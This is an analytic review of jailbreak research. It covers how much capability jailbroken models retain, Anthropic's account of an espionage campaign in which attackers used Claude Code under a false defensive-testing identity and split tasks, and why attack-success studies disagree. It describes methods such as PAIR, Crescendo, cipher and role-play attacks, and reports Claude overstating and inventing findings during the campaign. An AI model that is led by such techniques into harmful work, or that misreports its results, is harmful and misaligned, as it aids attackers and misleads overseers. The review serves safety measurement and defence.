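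jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions that the model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer.

The loss of accuracy from jailbreaking ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Many-shot jailbreaking left accuracy largely intact. The heaviest losses came from attacks in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. One of these, PAIR, cut Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school maths problems by 91%, from about 94% to about 8%. Simply cancelling the instruction to refuse restored normal accuracy, so the training or instructions that made the models refuse did not cause the loss.

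Souly and colleagues had identified PAIR as one of the few attacks that obtained useful answers. The two groups probably disagree because they graded answers differently. Souly and colleagues gave higher scores to specific and convincing answers, and a wrong answer can be both. Rewriting may also damage a maths problem more than a request for general advice, because changing one number changes the answer.

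Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8B to 405B, and found that the jailbreak tax, the proportion of accuracy a model loses when jailbroken, was about the same for larger models as for smaller ones. The tax was no higher on harder problems. If it stays the same as models improve, jailbroken answers will improve only in proportion to the answers that honest users receive.

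### A smaller tax on stronger models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reached a different conclusion about capability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 hid the request in a code. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might.

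Haiku 4.5 normally answered 64.6% of the GPQA Diamond science questions correctly. Under the jailbreaks, it averaged 39.1%. That is a drop of 25.5 percentage points, and dividing it by the normal score gives the relative loss:

(64.6 − 39.1) ÷ 64.6 = 39.5%

Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort fell only from 92.4% to 87.3%, a relative loss of 5.5%. The table gives the relative loss for all five tests.

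| Test | Haiku 4.5: normal | Haiku 4.5: jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6: normal | Opus 4.6: jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| Biology knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
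| DNA cloning problems | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |
| Average loss | | | 33.1% | | | 7.7% |

Most of Opus's average loss comes from the cloning problems, and without them the average would be about 3.5%. Maximum thinking effort raised Opus's normal score on the cloning problems from 75.8% to 97.0%, but raised its jailbroken score only from 62.7% to 73.2%. The relative loss therefore grew, even though an attacker would have received better answers.

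The accuracy attackers get from a jailbroken model rose faster than normal accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, Opus scored 1.4 times as high as Haiku normally and 2.2 times as high when both were jailbroken. To keep the number of correct answers per attack the same, Anthropic would have to make Opus comply less than half as often as Haiku. Jailbroken Opus at maximum effort also outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five tests.

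Much of the difference between models comes from their ability to read codes. Zhu and colleagues examined answers from three of the models and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Role-play and other attacks in ordinary language also reduced Haiku's accuracy considerably, but they generally reduced the accuracy of Sonnet 4 and the stronger models by less than 10%. A role-play jailbreak that works on Sonnet 4 or a stronger model therefore gives the attacker nearly all of that model's ability.

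Jailbreaks hurt reasoning more than recall. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on the test of biology knowledge. Letting the models reason before answering raised their scores without a jailbreak by about 25 points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 on the biology test. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning, much as Huang and colleagues had proposed for invented codes. They didn't test this explanation, and five tests are too few to establish the pattern. Haiku didn't show the pattern, probably because it often failed to decode the question.

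The kind of attack may explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from greater capability. If an attacking model changes or drops part of a question while rewriting it, even a capable target can't recover what is missing. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates that disguised the question but left it intact, so a model that was better at decoding it could answer it. Their models also covered a wider range of ability. In Nikolić and colleagues' study, the two larger Llama models normally scored 93.9% and 95.1% on the school maths problems, so an effect of capability would be hard to detect there.

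### From test questions to longer tasks

Multiple-choice scores understate how much a jailbreak can damage a weak model's performance, because a model that can't read the question can still guess. Guessing doesn't help an attacker who needs written instructions. With four options, guessing gives 25%. Haiku scored 39.6 points above that on GPQA Diamond normally and 14.1 points above it when jailbroken, so it lost about 64% of its advantage over guessing. By the same calculation, Opus lost about 8%.

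The questions were also harmless, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the losses would be similar on harmful ones. They expect other companies' models to follow the same trend, but they tested only Claude. Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average loss includes many attacks that would fail in practice. However, the strongest automated attack usually did get past them, and it barely reduced the models' capability. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not count on jailbreaks making it less capable.

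They also ran a preliminary test on longer tasks, in which the model worked as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. They gave a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing 30 open-ended biology tasks under each of nine jailbreaks. Its average score fell from 58.6% without a jailbreak to about 35% with one, a loss of 40% of its normal score. The same model had lost only 8–15% on the single questions.

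The jailbreak tax may therefore be much higher for the long tasks that a serious attacker would care about most. But the loss varied from under 2% to about 76% depending on the jailbreak, and the researchers had adapted attacks designed for single questions. An attacker who designed a jailbreak for an agent might lose less. The agent also repeatedly stopped using the codes it was supposed to use, which would make it easier for a monitor to catch in a real product.

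### False identity and split tasks in an espionage campaign

Real attacks are harder to learn from, because nobody can rerun them without the AI. The most detailed account of one is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, the company detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

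The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write programs and run commands. They falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play and describes it as the key to getting Claude to take part.

Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked, without showing Claude the wider plan. Each job looked legitimate on its own, so Claude had less reason to doubt the innocent explanation that the false identity provided. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much each method contributed. Neither method requires a model to decode anything, so Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that Claude would have kept most of its ability.

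Claude searched the targets' networks, found weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. It also tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

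The results were more modest than that division of labour suggests. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. Anthropic describes these errors as hallucinations. Models also make false statements of this kind to honest users, so the errors are not good evidence of a jailbreak tax.

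The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work the AI did, not how much it added to what the attackers could do. A well-resourced group using mostly standard, publicly available tools might have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude. The account also comes from Anthropic itself, which could see only what the attackers did through its models. It is good evidence that using a false identity and splitting up tasks can get a model to do extensive harmful work, but weaker evidence of how much the attackers gained.

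### Misuse reports from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It finds that the methods used in the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state espionage services to individuals.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they couldn't. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another case, criminals broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. These cases suggest attackers were getting more from the models than a year earlier, but Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found and says they are not typical.

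In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already broken into, but these accounts had higher risk scores on average. The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly with the other parts of the score (r = 0.28), which suggests that people without much skill can get substantial help. The 2025 espionage group received the maximum score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques, but the group stood out because it had Claude carry out long sequences of techniques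 with little human involvement.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in risk scores may partly reflect better detection. Their sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to analyse. The score is the sum of ratings for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so an account can score highly without having harmed anyone. It also does not separate help that required a jailbreak from help that Claude would have given anyway.

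In all the cyber cases in the September report, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. This supports the view that safety work can outweigh capability, but attackers may also have had less access to these models or have used them without being caught. Attackers still did serious damage with the other models, so a model doesn't have to be its developer's strongest to be worth jailbreaking.

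### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biological misuse is harder to assess from cases like these. WDBO, a US news station, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, but because the attempt was blocked, we can't tell what the attacker would have achieved. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much access to AI helps beginners in a real laboratory.

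The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested how much access to them helped rather than how well a jailbreak works.

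Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059).

The models may still have helped despite these results. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (less likely than without AI) to 2.62 times. People in the AI group also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't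 finish.

The trial is a useful check on the jailbreak tax results because both studies used tests of virology, laboratory protocols and cloning. Hong and colleagues used them to choose high-scoring models, and Zhu and colleagues used versions of them to measure what jailbroken models could still do. Despite their high scores, the models in the trial gave participants limited help in the laboratory, and often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words. A jailbreak that preserves a model's test scores may therefore still give a novice little practical help.

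Models stronger than the mid-2025 ones used in the trial might help novices more, and people who are better at prompting might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. But the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

The contrast with the espionage campaign probably has more to do with the users and the work than with the models. Claude could carry out much of a cyberattack itself, and its operators could find out fairly quickly whether a password worked. The novices had to do everything by hand, and they often didn't know enough to recognise a wrong answer before they had spent days acting on it.

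## Why studies of capability and jailbreaks disagree

Some studies have found that more capable models are easier to jailbreak, others that they are harder, and others that capability hardly matters. Ulurmak and Kurban, who reviewed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety, found that organisations use different attack scenarios, limits on attempts and judges. They conclude that the relationship between capability scores and robustness remains "under-characterized". Many of the conflicting results can be correct at the same time, because researchers use the term "attack success rate" for different measurements.

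### Opposite results from one study

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) got opposite results with the same models, questions and judge. They tested 59 small chat models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They asked each model 70 harmful questions, both as plain requests and with 11 jailbreaks.

The researchers then compared each model's rank on attack success with its rank on other measures, such as its MMLU score. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which has this formula when there are no ties:

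ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 5, 3, 4, 2 and 1 on attack success. The squared differences add up to 38, so ρ is 1 − 228 ÷ 120 = −0.9. In this example, the more capable models are generally harder to attack.

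The table gives the correlations with attack success for plain requests and two jailbreaks. The disguised attack puts the request inside a long piece of misleading text, and Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates over multiple turns.

| | Plain requests | Disguised attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | −0.71 | +0.55 | +0.54 |
| Amount of training text | −0.49 | +0.15 | +0.14 |

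Models with higher MMLU scores refused more plain requests, but the two jailbreaks succeeded on them more often. Researchers would therefore have concluded that capability makes models safer if they had tested only plain requests, and less safe if they had tested only Crescendo. The result also depends on how capability is measured, because the amount of training text had no clear relationship with the success of either jailbreak.

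The same pattern appears within the Qwen3 family, which includes a larger model that the researchers tested for comparison.

| Qwen3 model | Plain requests | Disguised attack | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 35.7% | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| 1.7B | 24.3% | 60.0% | 38.6% |
| 4B | 22.9% | 70.0% | 38.6% |
| 14B | 20.0% | 95.7% | 45.7% |

With only 70 questions, most of these rates could be off by about ten percentage points. The rise for the disguised attack is far too large to be chance, but the other two trends are less certain.

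Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at following a long or complicated attack, while weaker ones lose track of it. If so, the positive correlations may not continue among models capable enough to follow every attack.

Some of the 59 models are also related, so they provide less evidence than 59 independent models would. Seven are versions of TinyLlama, and others share designs and training data. The three MMLU correlations remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for running 65 tests, but that adjustment doesn't correct for similarities between related models.

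### Size, age and safety training

Some studies use model size as a stand-in for capability. In Wang and colleagues' results, size had almost no correlation with the average success rate across all attacks (+0.11), but a clear positive correlation with the success rate of the disguised attack (+0.50). Opposite trends for different attacks can cancel out in an average, and a different mix of attacks would produce a different average.

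Models of the same size can also behave very differently, which a comparison by size would miss. The seven versions of TinyLlama all have 1.1 billion parameters, but the share of plain harmful requests they answered ranged from 47% to 73%.

Safety training is a more serious problem, because newer models tend to be both more capable and better safety-trained. In the small-model study, the families that resisted plain requests best included Llama 3, Gemma, Phi-3 and Qwen, all from large companies. The strong negative correlation with MMLU may therefore partly reflect how much those companies spent on safety.

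Training can change how often a model answers harmful requests even when its size stays the same. Of two versions of MiniCPM 2B, one had an extra stage of training on which answers people prefer. That version answered 45.7% of plain harmful requests, while the other answered 18.6%. Wang and colleagues think the extra training rewarded helpfulness without including enough examples of refusal. Crescendo succeeded 47.1% of the time on both versions.

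The researchers also trained three vulnerable models on examples of the disguised attack. The average success rate across all attacks fell from 58% to 10%, but Crescendo's rate hardly changed. So the safety training that comes with newer models may hide the effect of capability on some attacks but not others. This could explain why more capable models were safer against plain requests but more vulnerable to Crescendo, although a comparison of public models can't prove it.

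Comparing models from the same family reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because developers often change the training data or methods between sizes without saying so.

### When a useless answer counts as safe

A model that misunderstands an attack may write something irrelevant. Most judges count this as a failed attack, as they would a refusal, so a model can appear safe only because it is incompetent.

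In the small-model study, the smallest MobiLlama model answered 52.9% of plain harmful requests, so it had little ability to refuse. Yet Crescendo succeeded against it only 1.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues used another model to rate how relevant each reply was to the attacker's goal. The model families that seemed to resist complex attacks best gave the least relevant replies, which suggests they had lost track of the conversation.

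An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison. Researchers try the same jailbreak on two models, using 100 harmful requests for each, and sort the replies into three groups.

| | Model A (weaker) | Model B (stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 20 | 60 |
| Useless answers | 65 | 10 |
| Useful harmful answers | 15 | 30 |

If a judge counts only useful harmful answers as successes, the attack success rate is 15% for Model A, the weaker model, and 30% for Model B, so Model A looks safer. If the judge counts every response except a refusal, the rates are 80% and 40%, and Model B looks safer.

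Leaving out the useless answers better shows how well each model refuses requests it understands. Model A understood 35% of the requests and gave harmful answers to 43% of those (15 of 35), while Model B understood 90% and gave harmful answers to 33% of those (30 of 90). These percentages are the two parts of the formula from earlier.

Model B is more dangerous today because it gives twice as many useful harmful answers as Model A. But Model B's safety training works better, so Model A would become the more dangerous of the two if its developer improved its understanding without improving its refusals. Two researchers could therefore both be right if one reported that capability increased the danger and the other reported that the more capable model was better at refusing.

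### Different attacks, tries and attackers

Developing a jailbreak takes work, so researchers often build one on a single model and reuse it on others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these transferred attacks from direct ones, which the attacker builds against the target itself. A transferred attack is usually a weaker test of the new target. Even within o1-preview, most of the human testers' prompts that succeeded at one level of reasoning failed at another.

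If an attack built on a small open model fails on a large closed one, the larger model may be more robust, or the attack may not suit it. The test can therefore make the larger model look more robust than it is. Building the attack on the large model and reusing it on the small one would create the opposite bias.

Even within a single comparison, attacks can get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published result in which a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. The new attack generated 392 replies for each request and kept the most promising one, while the older one generated a single final reply. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another.

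Repeating a request can often succeed without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success could have come from repetition.

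Allowing more tries per request raises the attack success rate more for some models than for others. A model that always answers the same 20 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the rest will still have a success rate of 20% after 50 tries at each, while one with a 20% chance of answering any request on each try will be close to 100%. If more capable models apply their rules more consistently, they will compare better with less capable ones in studies that allow many tries.

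Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the limits on two attacks could reverse which one succeeded more often. On Vicuna 7B, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, and one that uses nested fictional scenes succeeded 32% of the time. The rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 replies per request, while the fictional attack was allowed one. When each was limited to five, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fictional attack's rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also had fewer starting points in the second test, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

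An AI attacker can distort results by refusing to attack. In early trials by Owiredu-Ashley, who then trained a different attacker, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. The new attacker rarely refused, but all its refusals came against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which therefore faced fewer attacks than the other models. Refusals could also make a capable attacker with strong safety training look weak, so the capability-gap study removed its attackers' refusals first.

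### What the judge counts

The choice of judge can affect results more than the choice of model. Nguyen and colleagues used three judging methods on eight attacks against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. One counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Another was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions, which require a specific and convincing answer.

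An attack that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by the first method, 62.7% by the second and 2.7% by the third. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna, and 31 of them just translated the request back into English, which wasn't a refusal but didn't help the attacker.

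The judge can also change which model looks safer. The trained classifier rated the PAIR attack successful on 60% of requests to Llama 2 and 34% to the newer Qwen3, while the StrongREJECT judge rated it successful on 8% for Llama 2 and 20% for Qwen3. This reversal occurred in only one attack, with 50 requests per model. When results were averaged over all eight attacks, every judge ranked the three models in the same order. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so their results can't show which judge was right.

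Even judges who agree on what counts as harmful make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues show how these affect the reported rate:

reported rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Here a is the true attack success rate, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly flags, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In the paper's example, two systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured rate is 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

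A judge can report different rates of harmful answers for two equally harmful systems if it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. For example, half of each system's answers might be harmful. If the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, it will report a rate of (0.76 × 0.5) + (0.16 × 0.5) = 0.46. If it catches 90% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, it will report 0.60. Testing the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80% for both systems.

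AI judges' error rates vary with the model that wrote the reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four widely used AI judges with more than 6,600 human labels, covering replies from four models under several attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. For plain requests, one judge's accuracy was 45% on replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on replies from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Smaller models' replies were slightly harder for the judges to assess, so some apparent differences between more and less capable models may come from judging errors.

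These figures understate the judges' accuracy in normal use, because people labelled only replies that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. For the small-model study, Wang and colleagues used one of the same four judges and cite earlier work in which it agreed with people about 93% of the time. Both findings could be right if the judge handles clear cases well and borderline ones badly. The small-model correlations would then be least reliable for the weakest models, because they produce garbled replies most often.

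Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Requiring three judges to agree, as one of the multi-turn comparisons did, makes false alarms less likely but can't correct a mistake that all three share.

Judging errors also build up with repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and the errors are independent, an attacker who gets 50 tries per request will appear to succeed on about 39.5% of requests without obtaining anything harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for such errors by multiplying each reported success rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that relies on huge numbers of tries from the highest success rate to the lowest.

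Studies can also disagree because some of their test requests are harmless. One set that Chouldechova and colleagues examined counted a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence as harmful. They judged that only one of the ten questions in the set's political activities category would clearly break the relevant policy if answered. A capable model that correctly recognises such questions as harmless and answers them will look less safe than a model that refuses anything sensitive.

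### Reporting results that others can compare

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by reporting more than a single percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a study measures, checking that the test requests are harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. Other researchers can then use those error rates to correct the results, or at least to see which comparisons to distrust.

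Nguyen and colleagues add that an attack with five tries per request should be compared with sending the plain request five times, as well as once. The comparison with five plain requests shows how much the attack contributes beyond the extra tries. They also recommend reporting success at several budgets and using a final judge that did not help guide the attack. In their own study, the same model helped run two of the attacks and then graded them.

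*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops standard tests for AI, takes a similar approach. It tests each system with and without jailbreaks and standardises how testers run, grade and report the evaluation. This should make it easier to tell whether different results come from the systems or from the test procedures.

Statistical uncertainty also needs more attention. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A 50% success rate measured on 50 requests has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, larger than many of the differences between models that researchers have tried to explain.

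### An experiment that could separate the views

Better reporting would make existing methods easier to compare, but it can't separate the effects of capability from those of safety training in models that differ in both. Researchers need to train the models themselves to do that. They could take one model family at four sizes, all pretrained on the same data, and give every size identical safety training. They would use benchmarks to confirm that the larger models were more capable.

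Two kinds of attacker would then be used against each model size. One would be the same model throughout, to keep its capability fixed as the targets improved. The other would match the target's capability, and could be a copy of the target with its refusals removed. Human testers would also be useful, but they are harder to keep constant.

Each attacker would have ten messages per request in each of four conditions:

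- single-turn, with ten versions of the request in ten new chats
- persistent, with ten versions of the request in one chat
- escalating, with one conversation that moves gradually from harmless questions to the request
- role-play, with the request given to ten different characters in ten new chats

Sending the plain request ten times in new chats would provide a baseline. The first two conditions differ only in their conversation history, so comparing them would show what the history adds. All the attackers would prepare their messages against the model they were attacking, and the researchers would replace any attempt an attacker refused to write.

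Judges would record whether the model refused each request and, separately, how useful its answer was. Some requests should have answers that a program can check. The researchers could train all the models to refuse questions on a harmless subject, as in the work on the jailbreak tax, and then count correct answers. They would still need to include real harmful requests, because models may refuse those more firmly than the harmless questions.

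With 400 requests, the four attack conditions would need up to 128,000 replies, and the margin of error would be about five percentage points for a rate near 50%. People could check 100 replies for each combination of size, attacker and condition, including some that the automated judge marked safe. That would take 3,200 labels, fewer than half as many as *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected.

The three views predict different results:

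- If capability creates new weaknesses, larger models should give more useful harmful answers in at least some conditions. They should also comply with at least as many of the requests they understand, since otherwise better understanding alone could explain the increase.
- If capable models are harder to jailbreak, success should fall with size when the attacker stays fixed. When the attacker improves along with the target, it should change much less.
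- If safety work matters most, size should make little difference compared with a change in safety training. To test this, the researchers would need a second set of the same models with more safety training.

The results might well support different views in different conditions, as they did for the small models. For instance, larger models could be better at resisting persistence but worse at resisting escalation. The researchers should therefore publish a separate curve for each condition before calculating any average.

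Giving models of every size the same safety training also can't completely separate the effect of capability from the effect of the training. Larger models seem to learn more from the same examples, so some of the benefit of capability would come through safety training. Varying the amount of safety training at each size would at least show how much more the larger models gain from it.

Few groups outside the leading companies could afford to train several large models this way. A smaller experiment with open models is more realistic, but even its largest model might not understand some attacks that the best current models follow easily. The leading companies already have models of several sizes and could run the full experiment, but they would need to switch off the external safeguards during the test and let outside researchers check the judging.
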